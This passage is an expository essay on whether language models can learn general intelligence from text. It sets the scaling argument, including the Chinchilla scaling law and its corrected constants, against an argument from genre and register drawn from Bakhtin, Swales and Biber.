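# Can general intelligence be learned from text? The scaling argument and the argument from genre

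## What is being claimed when people say intelligence can be learned from text?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a piece of text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers adjust the program until its predictions closely fit an enormous body of writing, much of it from the public web. It can then translate, summarise, write software and answer examination questions, although nobody programmed rules for these tasks. Since OpenAI's GPT-3 drew attention to these abilities in the early 2020s, people have argued about how much a model can learn this way. Some expect that a model trained on enough text will develop something like human general intelligence. Others think it learns the habits of writing but little of the thought behind them.

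In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether "GPT-n", the nth model in the series, could do all human intellectual work as n grows without limit. Almost every part of that question needs explaining, starting with what these models do.

### Predicting the next token

A model processes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given "She filled the kettle and made a cup of", it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, such as 1/2 for "tea", 1/4 for "coffee", and 1/1,024 for "gravel" (these numbers are invented). During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the token the writer used, "tea", and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that "tea" would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this across the rest of the corpus, the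 text used to train the model.

The score that guides all this is the loss, the model's average surprise at the next token. The surprise at a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, "tea" at 1/2 costs one bit, "coffee" would have cost two, and "gravel" ten. Over a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | all the tokens before it)

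A lower loss is better, but the loss cannot reach zero because the same text can continue in different ways. Someone who fills the kettle might make coffee instead of tea. The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, calls this minimum loss the "intrinsic entropy of text", the noise that would remain after a model had captured every pattern, however hard.

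Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, points out that the logarithmic score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probabilities. Training therefore pushes a model towards reproducing the distribution of text in its corpus, with sense and nonsense in the proportions in which people published them. Given a prompt, the model outputs a sample of the text that tends to follow text like it. Usually the exact prompt never occurred in the corpus, and the model can respond only because training has also determined which different-looking contexts to treat as similar, which Shalizi calls smoothing. Much of the argument about whether models generalise, that is, succeed on cases absent from their training data, is about how good those similarities are.

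Developers call this first and largest stage of training pretraining, and they call the resulting model a base model. A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. As nost stresses, it was optimised to predict how a text goes on, including any mistakes. If the prompt reads like a muddled student's homework, the continuation with the lowest loss may well contain an error such a student would make. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability to give the right one.

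The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples they have chosen, or reward outputs that human raters or automatic checks approve. Shalizi describes the version with human raters as tilting the distribution away from that of the corpus. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, first defines a language model strictly as a system trained only to predict strings, then for convenience also calls the finished products "LLMs". Most people use the term for both, which makes it easy to credit text with an ability that came from somewhere else.

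### What would count as general intelligence?

Some definitions are based on breadth, so a system is generally intelligent if it does the range of things people do, about as well as people do them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychometrics to divide human abilities into ten areas, such as mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and visual processing, and gives each area 10% of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new things. A system must score 100% to count as AGI, and because each area is worth only 10%, strength in mathematics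 cannot make up for a zero in memory storage.

Some versions of the claim are looser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), replaces the yes-or-no verdict with five levels, the highest of which covers the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that it does, "by reasonable standards", a qualifier quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Salvaggio's critical reply, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), summarises their standard as sufficient breadth and depth across many domains, without requiring perfection. Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that doing well on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence.

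That objection rests on a different definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as the efficiency with which a system uses its built-in knowledge and experience to gain new skills, and treats skill as a product of intelligence. A developer can produce skill at any task known in advance, either by building the knowledge in by hand or by supplying unlimited training data. So a fair test has to control for the system's built-in knowledge (its "priors"), its experience, and how much the new task differs from both. On this view, a model that passes a law exam after training on trillions of words has shown skill, but not necessarily intelligence. It would show intelligence by learning an unfamiliar kind of task with about as little practice as a person needs.

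Pretraining can be compared to the head start that evolution gives people, but a web-sized corpus provides a far larger one. Chollet argues that evolution passes information into genes very slowly, so people have little inborn knowledge. He lists basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and elementary geometry.

The most ambitious definition drops the human yardstick. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they take "wide" as far as it will go, to every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that its total reward stays finite. In symbols:

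Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ runs over the environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Success means a high score, but the definition sets no threshold. Nobody can compute the sum, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to give simple environments more weight.

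The two theoretical definitions disagree about how to treat learning from text. Legg and Hutter regard adding resource limits to the definition as superfluous or wrong, because only a system's performance across environments matters. A system could have read every book ever written without scoring lower for it. Chollet thinks one has to subtract the effect of that reading when measuring the system's intelligence.

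In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) shows that whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition used. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric family, the skill-acquisition family, or the family that ranks systems by level of capability. Under the economic family, it could not be settled without evidence of machines replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so this is a demonstration rather than a measurement. But the definitions measure different quantities regardless of how he scored them.

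Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist who debated Aaronson, thinks the concept is ill-formed. He accepts the "general intelligence" of IQ research, a statistical summary of how people's test scores correlate, but rejects general intelligence as a power that a machine might have. He says descriptions of that power are either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or mystical (an ability to solve any problem). He defines intelligence as the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He therefore sees no reason to expect the best automated driver to be a good babysitter too.

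He adds that no logician has ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. This is hard to reconcile with the formula Legg and Hutter had published fifteen years earlier. Their starting point is nearly the same as his, but they add up performance over all environments, and he thinks the total is meaningless. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly holds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. Chollet partly agrees, noting that people can find close to the shortest route through a handful of points on a map but do worse than a crude rule of thumb when asked to find the longest.

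Chollet concludes from this that generality comes in degrees and is always relative to some scope, which seems the better conclusion. Pinker's objection counts against an absolute scale of intelligence, but we can still ask whether a model trained on text can handle new problems across the range of things people deal with. Most participants in the dispute mean something like this by general intelligence. *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* (Ishita, 2026), for example, defines it as the capacity to adapt flexibly to novel problems across diverse domains.

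### Three claims under one slogan

"Intelligence can be learned from text" can mean at least three things, and arguments slide between them.

The information claim is that text contains enough information to learn general intelligence. According to nost, predicting every word of a textbook on étale cohomology, a difficult branch of mathematics, would require being able to write one, and predicting a round table of leading economists would require coming up with their arguments. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore have a large share of human abilities, but nobody has such a predictor.

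The extraction claim is that training a model on prediction extracts those abilities. This could be false even if the information claim is true. Centuries of tables of planetary positions contain enough information to work out the law of gravitation, but a program could learn to predict the next row by fitting curves, without learning the law. Training might likewise stall once only the hard patterns remain. In 2021 nost saw little evidence either way on whether it would, and no way to tell how hard a pattern must be before training fails to learn it.

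The feasibility claim is that an amount of text and computing power somebody could actually assemble is enough. This could be false for every machine anyone will build, even if the information claim and the extraction claim are both true. The abilities people care about might depend on the last sliver of loss above the entropy of text, a difference so small that detecting it would require far larger test sets. The question is whether the next real gain in intelligence requires ten times more computing or a multiple with a hundred zeros. nost, who no longer endorsed everything in the essay by the time of publishing it, accepted that loss would keep falling and that perfect prediction would require most human abilities, but disagreed with enthusiasts about the speed of progress.

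Aaronson sets feasibility aside with his phrase about growing without limit. An enthusiast who argues that perfect prediction takes intelligence, and so the next model will be more intelligent, starts from the information claim and assumes the other two without arguing for them. A sceptic who says that the world will run out of text answers only the feasibility claim.

### One fact, three genres

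A corpus consists of texts, not bare information, and somebody wrote each text for some purpose and in some accepted form. The fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, for example, appears in a corpus only as part of such a text.

A textbook: "Because atmospheric pressure decreases with altitude, so does the boiling point of water. At 3,000 metres it is about 90 °C."

A recipe: "Boil eggs 8 minutes. At high altitude, allow 2–3 minutes more."

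Someone replies on a forum, "nothing wrong with your stove lol, you're at 9000 ft. Water boils cooler up there so beans take forever. Get a pressure cooker."

All three texts have much the same topic but differ in genre. A genre is a recognisable kind of text with its own purpose and conventions. The textbook explains and gives causes. The recipe gives instructions in the order the cook will follow them and leaves out the physics. The forum reply helps one person with one problem and can start in the middle of a conversation. Register is the pattern of grammar and vocabulary that goes with a situation of use, and it is the part we can count. The textbook has abstract nouns and a subordinate clause, the recipe has imperatives and drops its articles, and the reply has contractions and "lol". Style covers the remaining choices. For example, another cook could add jokes to the egg recipe without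 changing its genre.

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad treat the three terms as different perspectives on varieties of text, so a single text has a register, a genre and a style at once. Researchers who study training data often use the terms more loosely. *Register Always Matters* (2025), which sorts web text into classes such as news, reviews and song lyrics before training small models on them, uses "registers (or genres)" interchangeably. The looser usage is understandable, because software can count imperatives far more easily than it can identify a text's purpose.

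Suppose a model has trained on thousands of texts like these. It may have learned one fact and several ways of putting it, or several separate habits that each produce the right words in one kind of text. Either would work equally well on the next textbook, recipe or forum thread. But they would perform differently on a question that none of those texts covers, such as when the warden of a mountain hut asks whether ten minutes in boiling water still disinfects her instruments at 4,000 metres.

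Shalizi comes close to the view that models learn habits of this kind. He writes that large models have learned nearly all the formulas, templates, tropes and stereotypes of the written record. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which is live and belongs to a person, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in shared forms such as the alphabet. He thinks that models give access to intellect. He does not mean this as an insult. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), the outline of a talk, he calls human culture "pretty formulaic" too and sees nothing wrong with that. *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* makes a similar comparison with the stock phrases and plots that storytellers use.

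The scaling claim is that a model trained to predict text will, with enough text and computing power, develop a human-like ability to solve new problems across many domains. Proponents argue that people produced the training text by thinking, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting it must model more and more of how they think.

The argument from genre holds that a corpus is a collection of genres, each with its own purpose and conventions, and that a model learns those conventions by learning to predict the corpus. The model should therefore perform worse on tasks where none of those conventions help.

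Someone who holds the genre claim can accept that the text contains all the information. The disagreement is mainly about whether models extract it, since lower loss could come from modelling the writers' thinking or from learning the forms in which they wrote more and more precisely.

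## Why would predicting more text produce general intelligence?

In 2021 nost wrote out the argument that leads people to expect general intelligence from models like GPT-3, partly to mark the point where he stopped agreeing with it. It has four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computing power and data. This takes no new ideas, so somebody will do it.
2. Loss could go on falling until it reaches the entropy of text.
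3. A model that had learned every pattern in a large corpus would have a large fraction of all human abilities.
4. Loss falls fast enough for this to matter, so the next model somebody can afford to build will be noticeably more capable than the last.

He accepted the first three claims and rejected the fourth. This may seem strange, because one of the claims he accepted, the one about perfect prediction, looks like the boldest of the four.

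### Why perfect prediction would take intelligence

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern follows an imaginary model through training and asks at each stage what it still has to learn. Picking characters at random costs 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare brings this down to around 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Once the model has picked up which words tend to appear together, it is below 3. At about 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they can pass for human writing for a few lines. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits. (Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess upcoming characters in 1951 and estimated 0.6 to 1.3.)

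The early improvements in prediction are large and need no understanding, but the later ones are tiny. Take a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses about one bit compared with a model that always gets it right, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's seventy-odd characters. Any reader would notice the mistake, yet it barely affects the loss. The same is true of a story in which someone dies and is alive ten sentences later, or in which ice cream "melts" in a freezer. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest" because once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only by getting cases like these right, which takes reasoning, common sense and a grasp of what other people are thinking.

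Gwern calls this the pretraining thesis. It supports a broader scaling hypothesis. In its strong form, once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, scale matters, but researchers must first find the right algorithms, more or less one brain function at a time. Both forms apply beyond text, but text is relevant because a web-sized corpus contains such a variety of problems.

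A second version of the argument is about compression. A token's surprise in bits is roughly the length of the shortest code for it, so a model that predicts a text well can be used to store that text in less space. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) writes a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer argues that training searches for the most efficient compression of the data, and that the most efficient compression of a physics textbook is an understanding of physics. Someone who understands physics can work out how an unfinished argument continues without storing the ending.

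The Skeptic answers that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that handing him the finished theory would not have made him more intelligent. The training algorithm does the compressing and the language model is its output, so the model corresponds to the theory rather than to Einstein. This argument is close to Chollet's distinction between intelligence and skill, and it will only trouble people who already accept a similar distinction. Legg and Hutter, for instance, would not be troubled, because their definition of intelligence does not depend on where the theory came from.

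In the comments under his essay, nost objects that one can compress things without understanding them. I think this objection is stronger, whichever definition one prefers. He cannot summarise Alexander Grothendieck's treatise on algebraic geometry, but he can make the file much smaller with an ordinary compression program. He suspects that models do something similar, using regularities they have really learned, such as syntax, to store a huge number of half-remembered examples of things they have not learned.

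Gwern had already given a partial answer, which is that memorising takes more room in a network as the corpus grows. A table of tens of thousands of sums might take up no more room than a general method for addition, so training on a small corpus may not produce the method. But no table could hold all the arithmetic on the internet, and eventually the simplest way to predict it is to do arithmetic. This works well for addition, where millions of examples share one short rule, but less well for étale cohomology, about which people have written comparatively little. Gwern concedes that rare problems may have too few examples for a model to do better than memorise the answers.

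A third version of the argument, which people usually credit to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is that predicting a token well means modelling whatever produced it. Patel's Believer applies this to books, arguing that predicting the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene* requires understanding the gene-centred view of evolution, and that predicting a new short story requires understanding some psychology. This seems right for a perfect predictor, at least where the causes leave traces in the text. An imperfect predictor only has to model the causes if that is the easiest way to lower the loss further, and it may not be for the tables of planetary positions.

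The pseudonymous researcher janus argues in the essay *Simulators* that a model could become more capable than the best writer in its corpus, because it could learn, at most, the structure of the world implied by all the texts taken together. Suppose a harbourmaster records the times of high water, a newspaper prints the phases of the moon, and a captain complains in a letter about running aground. None of them needs to know that the moon causes tides, but a model that has to predict all three kinds of text would do better if it learned the connection. janus adds that extracting such knowledge may not be trivial, so the argument supports only the information claim.

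### What the scaling law measures

The first step of the argument, that loss will keep falling, has much better evidence behind it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a single formula to the final losses:

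L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the team fitted to their results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Each term is a separate source of surprise. E should equal the entropy of text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters predicts less well than an ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, because the model is trained on only D tokens and for a limited number of steps. Adding parameters shrinks A/N^α and adding text shrinks B/D^β, but neither changes E.

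The team used these results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

Doubling the text to 2.8 trillion tokens would lower the data term from 0.163 to 0.134, reducing the predicted loss by about 0.03 nats per token. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token would rise from about 14.4% to 14.8%, while the computing bill would roughly double. Halving the data term would take about twelve times as much text.

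The formula was immediately useful because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so developers with a fixed amount of compute have to choose between a larger model and more text. Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues had implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the training text. They reported results for 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, and Chinchilla had the lower loss on all of them.

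*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is compute. If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes with compute. Chinchilla's ratio was 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. Developers also care about the cost of running a model, which favours small models trained for longer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, had about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

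The constants are less secure than the general shape. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the same formula again. They got noticeably different values, including E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The original team confirmed the reason: their fitting program had stopped too early, because they had averaged the errors where they should have added them up. (The published exponents had also suffered from rounding.) Here is what the two sets of constants imply for Chinchilla:

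| | Original constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of text, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Gain from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Extra text needed to halve the data penalty | about 12 times as much | about 7 times as much |

The re-estimate roughly halves the data penalty and cuts the gain from doubling the data by two-fifths. It also shifts the estimated entropy of text by 0.12 nats, about four times the gain that the original constants predict from that doubling. So researchers know fairly well that loss falls smoothly with scale, but they are much less sure how much further it can fall.

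The entropy estimate also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, a filtered collection of web pages, which gave an entropy of about 1.87. There may also be a better formula. *Skaling* (2026) tests a modified version that more than halved the error in extrapolating to more data on one large set of training runs, though it was barely better on the most distant predictions.

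None of this settles the second step, that loss could fall to the entropy of text. Nobody has trained a model that reached E, which is the loss that remains when the two penalties are extrapolated to zero. If there were patterns that networks of this type couldn't learn at any size, E would include the resulting extra loss as well as the entropy of text, and the fit would look just as good.

### How much ability does a lower loss buy?

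The loss in the formula is an average over a mixed corpus. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on program code and 1.03 on chat logs from a computer help channel, and within a single text some tokens are far harder to predict than others. The same drop in the average can therefore come from very different changes in the losses on individual tokens.

The drop of 0.029 nats from doubling Chinchilla's data could mean that the model gives every correct token a probability about 3% higher than before (14.8% instead of 14.4%, say), which readers would probably not notice. Or it could mean that nothing changes on 99 tokens out of 100, while the probability of the correct token rises from 5% to 89% on the hundredth. If those tokens were the final steps of logical arguments, the model would have gained an important new ability. The formula gives 0.029 in both cases because it contains no term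 for what the model can do.

Critics of the scaling argument object that loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, not what else it can do, so a smooth loss curve does not assure that new abilities will keep appearing. Patel's Skeptic adds that models already predict the next token better than people do, so nobody should care about that score for its own sake.

The Believer replies that abilities have improved across a wide range of tests as loss has fallen, and that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The Skeptic is unimpressed by the tests. He points to a question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, about who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. A model trained on internet text could answer that from memory.

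Chinchilla and Gopher make a fairly clean comparison because they used the same amount of training compute, but Chinchilla had lower loss on every kind of text in the Pile. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. It did better on 51 of the 57 subjects, tied on two, and did worse on college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. I would not make much of the individual reversals (the mathematics test has only 100 questions, and the gap was five points). Still, lower loss went with higher scores in most subjects without guaranteeing an improvement in any particular one, and three of the four exceptions depend heavily on formal reasoning.

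nost had a more basic complaint about the evidence. Enthusiasts believed the fourth step because GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2, and he thought nobody had measured this properly. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, usually between 10 and 100, and letting the model continue. A better score on such a test can mean that the larger model is better at the task. It can also mean that it is better at working out which task the tester has in mind. When janus tried French-to-English translation with no examples, GPT-3's failures were often total: it might produce another French phrase and never attempt the translation. The examples seemed to help mainly by making the request clear. In another of janus's experiments, GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers correctly 28% of the time when asked in plain English, and 76% of the time when the prompt looked like documentation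 for a piece of Python code.

nost also pointed out that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tasks in OpenAI's own comparison. BERT-Large had received further training on each task, generally with more examples than GPT-3 saw. But if so small a model could do these things at all, they were not new abilities that had appeared at GPT-3's scale. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the tests had revealed, or making a model 500 times larger had added very little.

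The drop in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was probably smaller than enthusiasts thought. Gwern put it at about 50%, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another 30% would bring. But the 3.3 is in bits, and the 1.73 comes from OpenAI's fitted curve, which almost certainly uses nats. In nats, GPT-2's figure would be 2.3 and the drop about 25%. Even this is rough, because the two models were tested on different text. Either side could use the correction. A smaller drop is less impressive as progress in prediction, but if GPT-3 really was much more capable, then each reduction in loss added more capability than Gwern supposed. Gwern answered "I don't know" to the question of what future models would learn.

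nost then gave a reason to expect gradual improvement. Because training minimises average surprise, there is most to gain where a model is doing worst, so a growing model should become passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. OpenAI researchers had reported that very small models answered "George Washington" whichever president they asked about, and that only much larger ones got the order right. nost tried giving the models a list of presidents in order and looking at all the probabilities for the next name. Even when a small model's first guess was wrong, the right name was often among its top ten. What looked like a sudden understanding of presidents was the end of a long climb.

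He had read tens of thousands of samples from these models, and it seemed to him that larger ones made absurd mistakes less often, but that the mistakes were just as absurd. This is weak evidence about the models' ability, as he partly admits, because base models also imitate confused writers.

Gwern's slogan also fits nost's position well. If the last bits are the deepest, then the abilities people most want depend on removing the part of the loss that is hardest to remove. Each halving of the data penalty takes seven or twelve times as much text. Gwern takes the slogan as a reason to keep scaling, but nost could fairly conclude from it that those abilities will take a long time to arrive.

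The best reply came from janus, in a comment on nost's essay. Many tasks take a long series of steps, and one serious mistake ruins the result. Suppose a task needs 100 consecutive acceptable tokens. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time will finish about 1 attempt in 40,000. At 99% it will finish more than a third of them, and at 99.9% about nine in ten. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore make a useless model reliable within quite a short stretch of the curve. nost thought this was a good point, but noted that ordinary writing is also a long series of steps, and its quality had improved smoothly. The effect is dramatic only while the success rate per step is passing through a certain range, and a loss curve does not show when that will happen for a given task.

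### How has the 2021 forecast fared?

nost was willing to make predictions. Larger models would "de-noise" the strengths of small ones, making them more dependable without adding fundamentally new ones. They would be very useful but banal, able to automate routine work with language. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would remain a relative weakness, and "little will come of it".

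Nost had evidence against part of this before he published it. His July 2021 draft claimed that it was very hard to find any point where scaling suddenly produces an ability. By November he had learned of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied and often difficult tests, and added a correction. Its organisers had shown early results for four example tasks, two of which improved smoothly and two abruptly at around 100 billion parameters. A later commenter reported jumps on about a quarter of the BIG-bench tasks for Google's much larger PaLM models. Janus's arithmetic may explain some of these jumps, since a model can improve steadily on each step while the test gives no credit until every step is right. Nost's account of how models improve could then still be correct, but this would not help his prediction much, because a model that can finish a task still differs in practice from one that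 cannot.

He also withdrew his statement that nobody knew what GPT-type models could really do. A March 2021 paper had shown that they could compete with BERT models of similar size when adapted to a task with a better method. That made scaling look less wasteful than his comparison had suggested, although he knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

By the end of 2023 the evidence was mixed. Patel noted that Pinker had listed failures of common sense in ChatGPT, and that GPT-4, released a month later, did not repeat them. But GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs, and Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Patel thought that a model which reached the entropy of text could automate most cognitive labour, but he put the chance that his Skeptic was right at 30%.

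Those software scores are now long out of date, and so is the expectation that little would come of abstract reasoning. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. As a forecast of the systems people would be using a few years later, nost's expectation was too pessimistic.

But he was forecasting what would happen if developers made text predictors larger, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-3 in more than size. Its developers also trained it by reward after pretraining, so much of its mathematical ability could come from something other than text. nost had allowed for something like this in 2021, when he wrote that language models might one day become sub-systems in an AGI.

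## In what sense is text a set of genres?

In the scaling argument, a corpus is a record of how people think. Scholars of genre start from the more obvious fact that people wrote each text in it to get something done, usually in much the way others had done it before.

### Genre as something people do

The Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin shaped the modern understanding of the subject in *The Problem of Speech Genres*, an essay from the early 1950s. People communicate in utterances, such as orders, greetings, letters and novels, rather than in sentences, which are units of grammar. Each area of life develops its own fairly stable types of utterance, which Bakhtin called speech genres. He used the term broadly enough to cover both a one-word command on a parade ground and a novel. Complex genres also absorb simple ones, as when a novel contains letters, gossip and a speech in court.

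According to Bakhtin, a listener guesses the genre from the first few words and then has a rough idea of how long the utterance will last and how it will end. He also noticed that people with an excellent command of a language can be helpless in a setting whose genres they have never practised; a brilliant lecturer, for example, may have nothing to say at a party.

Carolyn Miller, a scholar of rhetoric, argued in *Genre as Social Action* (1984) that the action people perform with a genre defines it more than its form does. Eulogies exist because mourners treat different funerals as the same kind of occasion. Someone learning to give a eulogy learns not only its phrases but also what a speaker at a funeral may properly try to achieve.

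In *Genre Analysis* (1990), John Swales, a linguist who worked on academic English, defined a genre by the communicative purposes its members share, and argued that these purposes explain its form. His best-known example is the introduction to a research article, in which the writer shows that an area of research matters, points to a gap, and announces work that fills it. This order suits writers who compete for readers, because they have to create a need before they can offer to meet it.

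For both Miller and Swales, part of a genre lies outside the text. The mourners and the rival researchers influence the writing but may not appear in it, and a base model has only the writing to learn from. It can learn the usual order of an introduction from a million examples, but that does not establish whether it also learns the reason for that order.

### Measuring register by counting grammar

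Form is the part that software can count. The linguist Douglas Biber showed how to do this systematically in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), using 481 spoken and written English texts. His method works like this:

1. Choose grammatical features that earlier research had linked to particular uses of language. Biber chose 67, including contractions, past-tense verbs, nouns, prepositions, and the pronouns "I" and "you".
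2. Count each feature in each text, and convert the count to a rate per 1,000 words so that long and short texts are comparable.
3. Run a factor analysis, a statistical technique that takes the correlations between all the features and looks for a few underlying factors that would account for them. If texts with many contractions also tend to have many "you"s and few nouns, the three features will end up on the same factor, with nouns at the opposite end from the other two.
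4. Work out what the features on each factor have in common, and name the factor accordingly. Biber called the results dimensions.
5. Give each text a score on each dimension.

The most powerful dimension runs from "involved" to "informational". Texts at the involved end have many contractions, present-tense verbs, uses of "I" and "you", and verbs such as "think" and "feel". Texts at the informational end have many nouns, prepositions and long words. Biber explained the pattern by the circumstances in which people produce language. People in conversation are addressing somebody and have no time to plan, whereas the writer of a report has time to pack facts into noun phrases.

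To score a text, the analyst expresses each rate as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the whole collection, and then subtracts one group from the other:

score = Σ z(involved features) − Σ z(informational features), where z = (rate − mean) / standard deviation

As an invented example with only two features, suppose contractions average 15 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 15, and nouns average 180 with a standard deviation of 35. A forum reply with 45 contractions and 145 nouns per 1,000 words scores 2 − (−1) = 3. A textbook page with no contractions and 250 nouns per 1,000 words scores −1 − 2 = −3.

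In Biber's collection, conversations were at the involved end, and academic prose and official documents were at the informational end. Personal letters, though written, were closer to conversation than to academic prose. Biber's factor analysis used no genre labels, so it could have failed to separate the genres, although he had picked features that seemed likely to vary with use. Biber and Egbert later applied the same kind of analysis to web pages in *Register Variation on the Searchable Web*, concentrating on core grammar, whereas most earlier work had looked at emoticons and abbreviations.

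A language model can exploit the same correlations. After "nothing wrong with your stove lol", a contraction becomes more likely and a long abstract noun less likely, whatever the topic. Register slightly changes the odds of many tokens, so a model that recognises it early predicts the rest of the text slightly better. Getting the pronoun right in Gwern's sentence about Janelle and her ice cream improves only one prediction. This is a good reason to expect models to learn conventions early in training, and Gwern would agree, since he argues that reasoning comes last.

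According to *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019), most computational research long avoided the question by using either a supposedly representative corpus or only a few types of text. An exception from the 1990s is the thesis *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, which considers a program that must decide whether "given" is a passive verb. If the program pools examples from two registers, its estimate may be wrong for both, and the thesis concludes that "average English" may well not exist. It recommends training on a single register and accepting that the system will be reliable only on that register.

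Large language models can avoid the pooling problem because they compute each token's probability from all the text before it, so one model can have different expectations for a recipe and a statute. The advice to use only one register has not held up. In *Register Always Matters*, a small model trained on an unfiltered mix did better on average than any model trained on a single register. But according to the argument from genre, much larger models have a limit close to the one accepted in the thesis, which is that a system is reliable only in the registers it has seen.

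### Which genres are on the web?

Early collections of web genres usually began with a list of categories and then gathered pages to fit them, which made the web look tidier than it is. In *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*, Egbert, Biber and Davies instead asked ordinary web users about the situation and purpose of each page and built the categories from their answers. This produced the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), in which four people coded each page.

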